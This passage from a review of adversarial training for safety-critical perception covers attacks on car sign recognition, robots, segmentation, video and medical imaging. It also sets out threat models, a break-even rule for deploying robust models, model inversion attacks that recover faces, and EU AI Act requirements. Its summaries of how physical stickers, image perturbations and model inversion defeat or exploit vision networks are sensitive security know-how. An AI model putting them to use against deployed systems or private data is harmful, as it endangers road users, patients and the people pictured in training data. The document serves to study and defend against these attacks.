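The study also covers a narrow range of conditions. Three successes in three runs do not show that an attack always works, and the cars might respond differently at road speed or in poor light. Wang and colleagues had to recreate the attacks because the original code was unavailable. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test.

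These tests of commercial systems provide no direct evidence about adversarial training, because the manufacturers keep their models secret and outsiders can't tell whether robust training helped make the attacks fail. The results do show that an attack can be much more successful against a network alone than against a complete car.

### Segmentation and video

A driving system must find a sign in the scene as well as identify it. Many driving systems also use semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. An attacker then has many predictions to change instead of one.

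The share of pixels classified correctly can hide failures on small classes, just as overall accuracy can for classifiers. Researchers also report intersection over union, which compares the true and predicted regions of each class, as the bird-locating test did with boxes. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80 of them plus 20 background pixels, the two regions share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the score is 80/120, or 0.67. If the model misses the pedestrian entirely, the score is zero. Averaging the scores over classes gives small classes as much weight as large ones.

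*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) introduced attacks designed for semantic segmentation. An ensemble of them, called SEA, was much more effective than earlier attacks, which suggests that earlier tests overstated the robustness of segmentation models, as tests of image classifiers did before AutoAttack. SEA doesn't yet include strong attacks that work without access to the model's gradients.

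The same paper reduced the computation needed for robust training by starting from a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet. The classifier can serve as the backbone, the part of a segmentation network that computes features. Because these features are already fairly robust, the network needs less additional adversarial training. Developers still have to check how accurately the finished network labels unaltered street scenes.

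Clean performance also matters because it may affect how well a network handles ordinary corruptions. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested versions of one network design on almost 400,000 corrupted images, including street scenes. The versions that performed better on clean images were usually also more robust to corruption. If this also holds for adversarially trained networks, their loss of clean accuracy could make them less reliable in bad conditions, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the effect would depend on the corruption.

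Adversarial training can be harder for video systems because the labels may be too coarse. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look for events such as accidents or violence in recorded video. Each training video is labeled only by whether it contains such an event, so a common approach is to score each frame and use the highest score for the whole video.

Suppose a model gives three video frames anomaly scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20. The gradient of the highest score depends only on the first frame, so an attack on that score during training leaves the second almost untouched, even though its score is nearly as high. After deployment, an attacker could change every frame. Nafez and colleagues therefore use a trained model to label individual frames, then attack each frame during training. Because these labels contain mistakes, the researchers also distort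 moving regions of normal videos to create artificial events with known timing.

The paper reports much better performance under attack than earlier methods and competitive performance on unaltered video. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the abstract gives an average of 71.0% and the introduction gives about 53%.

### A robot that responds to gestures

The clearest evidence from a physical machine comes from *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), which tested a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network uses camera images to recognise gestures that switch this following mode on or off. A second network uses distance measurements from a laser scanner to steer.

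The researchers trained versions of the gesture network with the fast gradient sign method, limiting the change to each pixel to one or two brightness levels. Each version then controlled the robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and a person in a surgical mask. They counted only misread gestures that changed the robot's mode.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy on recorded images | Accuracy on training images under attack | Misread gestures on the robot |
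|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 98.4% | 99.7% (no attack) | 2 |
| 1 level | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2 levels | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

The smaller budget caused no extra misread gestures, but the larger one caused nine times as many, spread over all seven scenarios. Lechner and colleagues call these transient errors, which are isolated mistakes among inputs the network otherwise handles correctly. Robots process many images per second, and at ten per second, a 1% error rate means one mistake every ten seconds on average. Here, a single mistake could start or stop the robot.

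However, the robot's worse behaviour reflects training that failed to make the network robust, so this was a poor test of what adversarial training can achieve. The network trained with the larger budget classified only 32.5% of its own attacked training images correctly. About 45% of the full collection of gesture images show the "idle" class, so always answering "idle" would do better. The researchers also trained only the last few layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which gave it little chance to replace fragile features in its earlier layers.

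They used a different kind of robust training for the steering network. They defined sets of laser readings that indicate an obstacle within 20 centimetres and trained the network so that it provably never chooses "forward" for any reading in those sets. With standard training, the robot completed all seven navigation scenarios, but the researchers could construct a reading that made the network choose "forward" with a large object ten centimetres away. With the three levels of safety training, from least to most strict, the robot completed five, four and none of the seven scenarios.

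These failures occurred in particular situations rather than at random, and Lechner and colleagues call them conditional errors. At the first two levels, they happened only while the robot was moving forward in conditions close to those where the guarantee forbids forward motion. Their third category, systematic errors, covers a network that performs badly on all inputs.

They also proved that a network's average loss is no higher inside the protected sets than outside them. The proof assumes that the total training loss stays at or above the safety limit, while training keeps the loss inside the sets below it. These conditions already imply most of the conclusion, so the scenarios on the physical robot are better evidence.

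### Larger networks for gestures

Lechner, Amini and colleagues repeated the gesture experiment in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), with larger networks, better training methods and all layers trainable. They collected 459 new images that resembled the robot's working conditions to measure clean accuracy, but did not run the new networks on the robot.

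Some networks also used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which changes both the image and the network's weights in a harmful direction during training. This is meant to help robustness carry over to new images. The table shows average results over five training runs, with attacks of up to 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
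| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 1/255 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small transformer | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Small transformer | Adversarial, 4/255, with AWP | 85.5% | 58.3% |
| Large transformer | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | Adversarial, 2/255 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| Large transformer | Adversarial, 8/255, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different images. Accuracy under attack is measured on images from the original collection, which were probably easier, so it can exceed clean accuracy. The attack was a basic iterative method, and AutoAttack would probably cause more errors.

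Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The large transformer is an exception. With AWP, its accuracy under attack rose by 69 points, and its clean accuracy was three points higher than with standard training. However, the small transformer with standard training was the most accurate network on clean images. It made about half as many errors as the robust large transformer, or about five fewer per hundred images.

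Some of the worst results come from training that collapsed. When trained at 8/255, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 had about 42% clean accuracy and 44% accuracy under attack. A network that always answered "idle" would get almost exactly these scores, and no attack could change its answer. It would be useless for controlling a robot despite its non-zero robust accuracy.

Larger steering networks helped less. The best network with the mildest safety guarantee reached 78.7% accuracy on recorded laser scans, compared with 85.7% for the best standard network. Earlier tests on the robot suggested it needs more than 80%.

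### Driving in a simulator

The same researchers trained networks to predict the road's curvature from a car's camera and then let them steer in a simulator built from recorded driving data. The training images came from summer and winter. Each network drove 200 times in summer and winter conditions, using separate recordings, and another 200 times in autumn and at night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

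Most standard networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. A larger convolutional network and a transformer tolerated strong adversarial training better than the small baseline did, but no network drove safely at the larger training budgets. Adversarial training made every design perform worse in autumn and at night, and no adversarially trained network handled these conditions.

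These runs had no attacker, so the crash counts measure the harm adversarial training does to ordinary driving, not the protection it gives against attacks. The networks were also small, with at most 7.7 million weights, and none combined all the improvements that helped in the gesture task. The results are still important because they show the effect of steering mistakes over time. A car that steers slightly wrong sees the road from an unusual position and may then make a larger mistake, whereas a classifier's mistake on one test image doesn't affect the next.

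The poor results in autumn also fit the earlier finding that robust models often lose more accuracy when familiar backgrounds change. The driving experiment did not separate changes in scenery from changes in light, so it can't show which one caused the crashes.

### A similar trade-off in the controller

A controller usually combines a network's output with a prediction of how the vehicle moves. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019) that this step can have its own trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

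They studied a linear filter that updates its estimate x̂ of the vehicle's state at each step:

x̂(t + 1) = Ax̂(t) + K[y(t + 1) − CAx̂(t)]

Here A describes how the vehicle moves, y is the camera measurement, and C relates the vehicle's state to that measurement. The filter predicts the next state, compares the predicted measurement with the real one, and corrects its estimate. The gain K sets how much weight the camera measurement gets in that correction. When the noise levels are known, the Kalman filter uses the gain that makes the estimate most accurate.

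A single estimate shows why accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose a car's position varies around a known average with a variance of 4, and the camera's error has a variance of R. If the estimate moves from the average towards the camera's reading by a fraction K, the expected squared error is

4(1 − K)² + K²R

In clear weather, with R = 1, the most accurate choice is K = 0.8. If rain raises R to 9, a filter that trusts the camera less does better:

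| Trust in the camera | Squared error in clear weather | Squared error in rain |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0.8 | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| K = 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

The error rises by K² for each unit increase in R, so a lower K makes the estimate less sensitive to changes in the noise. Al Makdah and colleagues proved a general version of this for filters that run over time. The lowest achievable sensitivity strictly falls as the permitted error in normal conditions increases, until the filter no longer uses the camera.

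They also simulated a vehicle following a set path. The Kalman filter tracked the vehicle better under the expected noise, but a filter that relied less on measurements did better when the noise was much larger. A trade-off also appeared with camera errors from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather, although these errors did not follow the normal distribution that the proof assumes.

The trade-off depends on the gain staying fixed when the weather changes. If the car in the example detected the rain and recalculated K as 0.31, the squared error would be 2.77, lower than with either fixed setting. The car could still use K = 0.8 in clear weather. A system that recognises poor conditions can therefore avoid much of the loss.

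Al Makdah and colleagues' theorem shows how a less accurate network affects the rest of the system. If adversarial training makes position measurements noisier in ordinary conditions, R is larger even in clear weather, and a well-tuned controller has to give less weight to the camera. The theorem doesn't show that adversarial training must reduce accuracy, because it covers average errors under changed noise, not the worst perturbation of an image.

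### Medical images

In medicine, an attacker might alter a stored scan to support a false insurance claim or make a drug trial look more successful. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) gives these examples and tests whether adversarial training can protect diagnostic networks without making them less accurate. The tests used chest X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans of lungs and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of knees.

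Their main change concerns batch normalisation, a common step in neural networks. For each feature, it subtracts the average over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Attacked images can have different averages from clean ones. If a feature averages 2 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, a shared average of 2.5 fits neither group. Han and colleagues therefore gave the network two sets of normalisation parameters, γ for clean images and γ′ for attacked ones, while it shared all other weights θ:

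min over θ, γ, γ′ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, γ; x, y) + max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, γ′; x + δ, y) ]

They measured diagnostic accuracy with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Ordinary adversarial training significantly reduced AUC on the knee and lung scans. The drop was smaller on chest X-rays, where the training set had 191,027 images. When Han and colleagues used separate normalisation, they found no significant difference from standard training on any of the three datasets. When they trained on only 1% or 10% of the X-rays, the robust network was worse at recognising most diseases, which supports the view that robust training needs more data.

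Some results were weaker than the average. Robust networks were less accurate and less consistent at detecting pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the X-rays. On 22,433 X-rays from a different collection, the network with separate normalisation performed about as well as the standard one overall, but slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. A hospital using the network on its own patients would face a similar change in data.

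The attacks were also very small. In the X-ray experiment that tested robustness, the training budget was 0.005, or about 1.3 of 255 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Attacks of up to 0.01 badly misled the standard network but had only a limited effect on the adversarially trained one. Networks on CIFAR-10 also lose little clean accuracy at such small budgets, so separate normalisation might not prevent a loss at larger budgets.

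Anyone using the network must also choose between its two normalisation settings. Han and colleagues found that switching between them greatly changed the loss surface, and that the clean-image setting preserved accuracy. As with Hou and Liu's network, good accuracy with one setting and robustness with the other would not show that either setting provides both.

Six radiologists then rated gradient maps for 100 images from each dataset on a scale from 0, for a map with no relation to the disease, to 5, for a map that clearly pointed to it.

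| Images | Standard | Adversarial, shared normalisation | Adversarial, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The differences were statistically significant on all three datasets. Adversarial training itself produced most of the improvement for X-rays and CT scans, while nearly all of the improvement for knee MRI came with separate normalisation. Even the best maps scored only about half the maximum.

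This is better evidence than the informal judgements in many studies of robust gradients, because the raters were specialists and used a fixed scale. However, they judged whether a map pointed to the disease, not whether the network had used the highlighted pixels. The experiment also did not measure whether the maps helped radiologists diagnose better.

In the knee scans, maps from the network with shared normalisation often highlighted fluid in the joint, which can accompany an injury but has many other causes. The low ratings could mean that the maps were misleading, or that they correctly showed a network relying on the fluid. In the second case, the maps would deserve their low scores for locating the injury, but a radiologist would still learn something important from them.

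## When is adversarial training justified for safety-critical perception?

Adversarial training makes a perception system safer only if the attacks it prevents would have done more harm than the extra mistakes the system makes on ordinary images. Developers can measure those mistakes before release, but they can rarely measure how often people will attack the system or by what means.

### The case for and the case against

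An attacker can choose to cause an error at a busy junction, while an ordinary misclassification may happen on an empty road. White-box attacks at the usual budgets also succeed nearly every time against a standard network. An attack that works once may work again. If thousands of cars run the same network, one sticker design could fool all of them, whereas ordinary errors happen in different places at different times.

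The case against is that few real attackers would limit themselves to tiny changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of them assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real situations that fit different kinds of attacker:

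| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, with changes nobody could notice | None found |
| A given image, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
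| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The standard threat model most resembles the table row with no example. The fraud that Han and colleagues describe, in which someone alters a stored medical scan, comes closer to that model because the altered scan may have to look untouched to a doctor. But a fraudster with access to the files could instead substitute a sick patient's scan, which would fool both the doctor and the network.

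Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and defeats every classifier. Wind also blows signs down, so cars already need to stay safe when they detect no sign. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. They still doubt the value of a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but is less accurate on ordinary signs.

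They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and relies on an ordinary image that the model gets wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier, because it raises the error rate on ordinary images.

Robustness may not carry over to other attacks either. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the strongest defence on that dataset, by changing background pixels freely while leaving the digit readable. The network got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, typically within about six tries.

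Some newer evidence on what attackers do comes from network intrusion detection rather than computer vision. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS: Is Less More?* (2026) cites an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detection system. This is only weak evidence that gradient-based attacks on perception are rare, because a successful attack might go unnoticed and cameras face different attackers.

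The 2018 paper includes an objection by one of its co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, to part of its argument. He thinks that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He also considers it too optimistic, in most cases, to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He thinks developers should instead estimate the conditions in which they will use the model.

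### A break-even rule

We can write this advice as a calculation. Let q be the share of inputs that someone attacks, L the clean accuracy that the robust model loses, and G the accuracy it gains under attack. Let c be the cost of an error on an attacked input, relative to an error on an ordinary one. The robust model does less harm overall if

q × c × G > (1 − q) × L

The left side is the harm it prevents, and the right side is the harm it adds. The two are equal when

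q = L / (L + cG)

In Bunzel's comparison, robust ImageNet models are on average 8.52 points less accurate on clean images than standard models with the same architecture, and their robust accuracy averages 46.69%. If the standard model gets every attacked image wrong, G is 46.69 points. If errors on clean and attacked images are equally harmful, adversarial training breaks even when 8.52/(8.52 + 46.69), or about 15%, of all inputs are attacked. If an error on an attacked image is 100 times as harmful, that share falls to about 0.2%.

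The same calculation gives these break-even shares for the other RobustBench tracks:

| Track | Equal cost | Attacked error costs 10 times more | 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 4.4% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.3% | 4.2% | 0.43% |

The CIFAR-100 row uses the gap for exact architecture matches, which is more reliable than the overall average. The change in clean accuracy also varies widely between models, from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39 on ImageNet. When a model gains clean accuracy, adversarial training is justified even if no one attacks the model.

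Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an earlier calculation of this kind by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, which compares an undefended model with two robust ones under a ten-step attack. The robust model trained with adversarial logit pairing was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other was never the best choice, although it had higher clean accuracy than the logit-pairing model and higher robust accuracy than the undefended one.

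A model with intermediate clean and robust accuracy may not be the best choice at any attack rate. Suppose three models have clean accuracies of 80%, 72% and 70%, and robust accuracies of 0%, 20% and 50%, respectively. If attackers alter one input in six, the first and third models are each right 66.7% of the time, and the second is right 63.3% of the time. The first model is best if attacks are rarer, and the third is best if they are more common.

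Even a 0.18% share of attacked pictures is high for a car, because it amounts to about 6.5 seconds of attack in every hour of driving. If each attack lasts two seconds, while the car approaches a sign, the car would have to meet one about every 18 minutes.

Adversarial training is much easier to justify if errors under attack are far more harmful than ordinary ones. If a wrong frame during an attack were a million times as harmful as an ordinary wrong frame, a single two-second attack in about 3,000 hours of driving would be enough to justify it. That ratio is possible because a car can usually ignore one wrong frame if the next is right, while two seconds of wrong frames may cause a crash. Most of the disagreement about adversarial training in cars is therefore about the share of frames under attack and the relative harm of errors on them, both of which are very hard to estimate.

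### What the rule leaves out

Average accuracy doesn't show differences between classes. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on cats by 23.5 percentage points and gave 17.3% robust accuracy on them. If errors on clean and attacked images are equally harmful, attackers would have to alter 58% of all cat images before the robust model was the better choice for cats. For cars, the share is only 6%. If pedestrians were as hard for a driving system to recognize as cats were for that network, choosing a model by its average accuracy could put pedestrians in more danger.

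The accuracy that adversarial training gains under attack also depends on the attack. A realistic attacker may not know the network's weights, and most of the sticker attacks on commercial cars failed. If a weaker attack left the standard model with 60% accuracy and the robust one with 70%, the gain would be only 10 points. With the average ImageNet loss, the break-even share of attacked images would then rise to 46%, assuming errors on clean and attacked images are equally harmful. Adversarial training gains nothing if the attacker puts a bag over the sign, so such attacks could not justify the lost accuracy, however common they were.

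Attackers also adapt to defenses. If a manufacturer announces that its cars resist small perturbations, attackers may switch to large stickers, which would reduce the robust model's advantage. But an unprotected system might attract more attacks than its developer would expect from past experience, which would strengthen the case for a robust model.

The rule also treats each image as a separate decision, but a car combines information from many images. This makes isolated mistakes less harmful, which favours the robust model, but it also makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign, which favours the standard model. Ordinary errors can also persist across images, since a network that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose will probably fail again in the next frame.

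### Do readable gradients add to the case?

The rule has no term for readable gradients because they do not prevent errors by themselves. They could help engineers find and correct faults, as when online workers identified spurious features in a robust ImageNet network. Radiologists also rated gradient maps from robust networks higher, but the ratings are not evidence that the maps improved diagnosis.

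Aggarwal and colleagues obtained readable gradients at 1/255 without losing clean accuracy. Readable gradients are therefore a reason to consider mild robust training, but not to accept the accuracy losses that often come with training at 8/255.

Developers can also leave the standard model in use and employ a robust network only to inspect it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, do this with counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that show what would have to change for a model to give another answer. The usual way to find one is to minimise

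r(x*, x) + λ ℓ(f(x), y′)

where x* is the original image, r measures its distance from the altered image x, and the loss ℓ is small when the classifier f assigns x to the new class y′. If r compares pixels, the search often returns an adversarial example, which changes the answer but explains nothing to a person.

Zaher and colleagues instead measure distance by the activations in several layers of a robust ResNet-50. They also restrict the search to images that a generator can produce. Their method has three main steps:

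1. Find the generator inputs that reproduce the original image and an arbitrary image of the target class.
2. Connect the two with a series of intermediate images, and adjust these so that the robust network's activations change smoothly and as little as possible along the way.
3. Let the end of the path move towards the original image, while a growing penalty keeps the standard classifier's answer at the target class.

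On photographs of animals, the resulting images changed the standard classifier's answer 95% of the time, compared with 92% to 98% for four earlier methods. They also looked more realistic, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 8.3, against 12.7 for the next best method. A version of that measure based on a robust network gave 9.1 against 28.3. This version may favour a method built on robust features, but the method also scored best on the standard measure.

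The method's weakness for an audit is that it is designed to avoid fragile patterns that the standard classifier may depend on. If a tumour classifier responded to faint scanner noise, the explanation might show a plausible change in the tissue and not the noise. An auditor would therefore also need to attack the deployed model directly. Zaher and colleagues tested the method on images of animals, faces and plant leaves. A street scene with many objects would be much harder to generate.

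### A possible cost to privacy

Aligned gradients may also help an attacker recover private training data. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition network uses an image generator to search for a face that the network identifies as a chosen person. The generator can produce only natural-looking faces, so the search should work better when the network's gradients point towards natural-looking changes.

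In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) attacked networks trained on two collections of celebrity faces. They used a separate classifier to check whether each reconstructed face matched the intended person. The table shows the match rate for a ResNet-152, as measured by a standard classifier and by an adversarially trained one.

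| Network under attack | FaceScrub, standard judge | FaceScrub, robust judge | CelebA, standard judge | CelebA, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarially trained, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy when the standard judge evaluates the reconstructed faces, but to weaken it when the robust judge does. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct. The robust judge may be better at detecting the visible facial structure that people would recognise, or it may be biased towards images made from a network with features similar to its own. Asking people to identify the reconstructed faces would help settle which explanation is right.

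The leak was also larger than the published attack showed. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, the standard judge's figure for the larger-budget FaceScrub network rose from 43.0% to 63.2%. Across many networks and privacy defences, more robust models generally leaked more.

It is less certain that aligned gradients are the reason. A direct measure of alignment predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.085 on networks outside the fitted group. Clean and robust accuracy together predicted it better, with values between about 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the attack and the judge.

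The risk of model inversion matters most for systems whose classes are individual people, such as face recognition at a secure entrance. Inverting a road-scene network's "pedestrian" class would probably produce a generic pedestrian. The attack also seems less threatening for diagnostic networks, whose classes are usually diseases rather than patients.

### Protecting the whole system

Adversarial training protects only the network, while other measures can limit the damage when the network is wrong. A printed pattern may fool a camera, but it doesn't change the distance that radar or a laser scanner measures, so a car could still brake for an obstacle. But those sensors cannot read a speed limit sign, and an attacker may try to fool several sensors at once.

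Suppose a second sensor catches 90% of camera errors, whether or not an attacker caused them. Total harm then falls by 90% with either network, and the choice between them stays the same because both sides of the break-even rule shrink by the same factor. The case for a robust network becomes weaker if the sensor catches a larger share of attack-caused errors than of ordinary ones, which could happen when an attack affects only the camera but bad weather affects both sensors.

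Developers can also check or clean each image before classifying it. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. If someone attacks one image in 100,000, and a check catches 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary images, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At 30 images a second, false alarms would come about every three seconds. A car cannot stop for each of them, though it could slow down if alarms persisted.

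Some defences clean an image by compressing and decompressing it to try to remove the perturbation. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested such defences with attacks designed to get around them. One compression model, Hyperprior, seemed robust when attackers used gradients computed through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed when they used substitute gradients. Models that produced more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. Image cleaning therefore needs the same careful testing as adversarial training. A decompressor that adds realistic detail might also invent or remove something important in a scan.

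Human fallback works best when the person has time to step in. A radiologist can examine a scan before anyone acts on the network's answer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over. The driver also needs a warning, and a network under attack may assign high confidence to a wrong answer and so trigger no warning.

### What law and standards ask for

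European law requires protection against adversarial examples in some systems but does not prescribe adversarial training. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers robustness to errors and faults, which can be achieved through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Much of what researchers call adversarial robustness therefore counts as cybersecurity under the Act.

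A developer might meet these requirements with adversarial training, other protections or both. But if adversarial training sharply reduced accuracy, the accuracy requirement in the same article could be harder to meet. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not explicitly require them to compare it with a standard model's, so a buyer might not learn how much adversarial training reduced accuracy.

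In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find legal and technical shortcomings in these provisions. They hope to inform the harmonised standards and benchmarks that will define terms such as "appropriate" more precisely.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in transport infrastructure and in robot-assisted surgery among high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these uses. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The National Law Review names medical devices among these products.

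Some systems may never have to comply. Before the EU adopted the change, Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act exempts systems already on the market unless their makers significantly modify them. Article 111 of the Act makes an exception for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to cars through rules made under vehicle-approval laws rather than directly through Article 15. The Act's full title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists two of these laws, Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144, among those the Act amends.

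Developers can also draw on voluntary guidance. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow these documents still have to justify their choice of model for their particular system.

### When each choice is defensible

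Deploying an adversarially trained model is easiest to justify when attackers can alter digital images directly, a successful attack would do far more harm than an ordinary error, and the model loses little accuracy on unaltered images of any important class. A network that screens stored scans for insurance fraud might meet these conditions. The developer should compare the adversarially trained network with a standard model trained on the same data, and test both with attacks designed for the complete system.

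Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget is a reasonable precaution if the developer's own tests show almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. It does not justify claiming that the system is secure against larger perturbations.

A standard model is the better choice for a camera that will mostly operate in fog, darkness and unfamiliar scenes, provided the rest of the system can cope when the model's output is completely wrong. The developer should assume that a skilled attacker can defeat the network, then test what the vehicle or robot does next. If a single wrong classification could still injure someone, the developer needs another safeguard, and combining standard and robust networks may be worth the extra computation.

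Using a robust network only for inspection avoids any loss of accuracy in the deployed system. This is defensible as long as auditors do not take the robust network's explanations as a full account of what the standard model uses. If the training data show identifiable people, an attacker who obtained the robust network might be able to reconstruct their faces. The developer should therefore protect it as carefully as the deployed network, or train it on public images.
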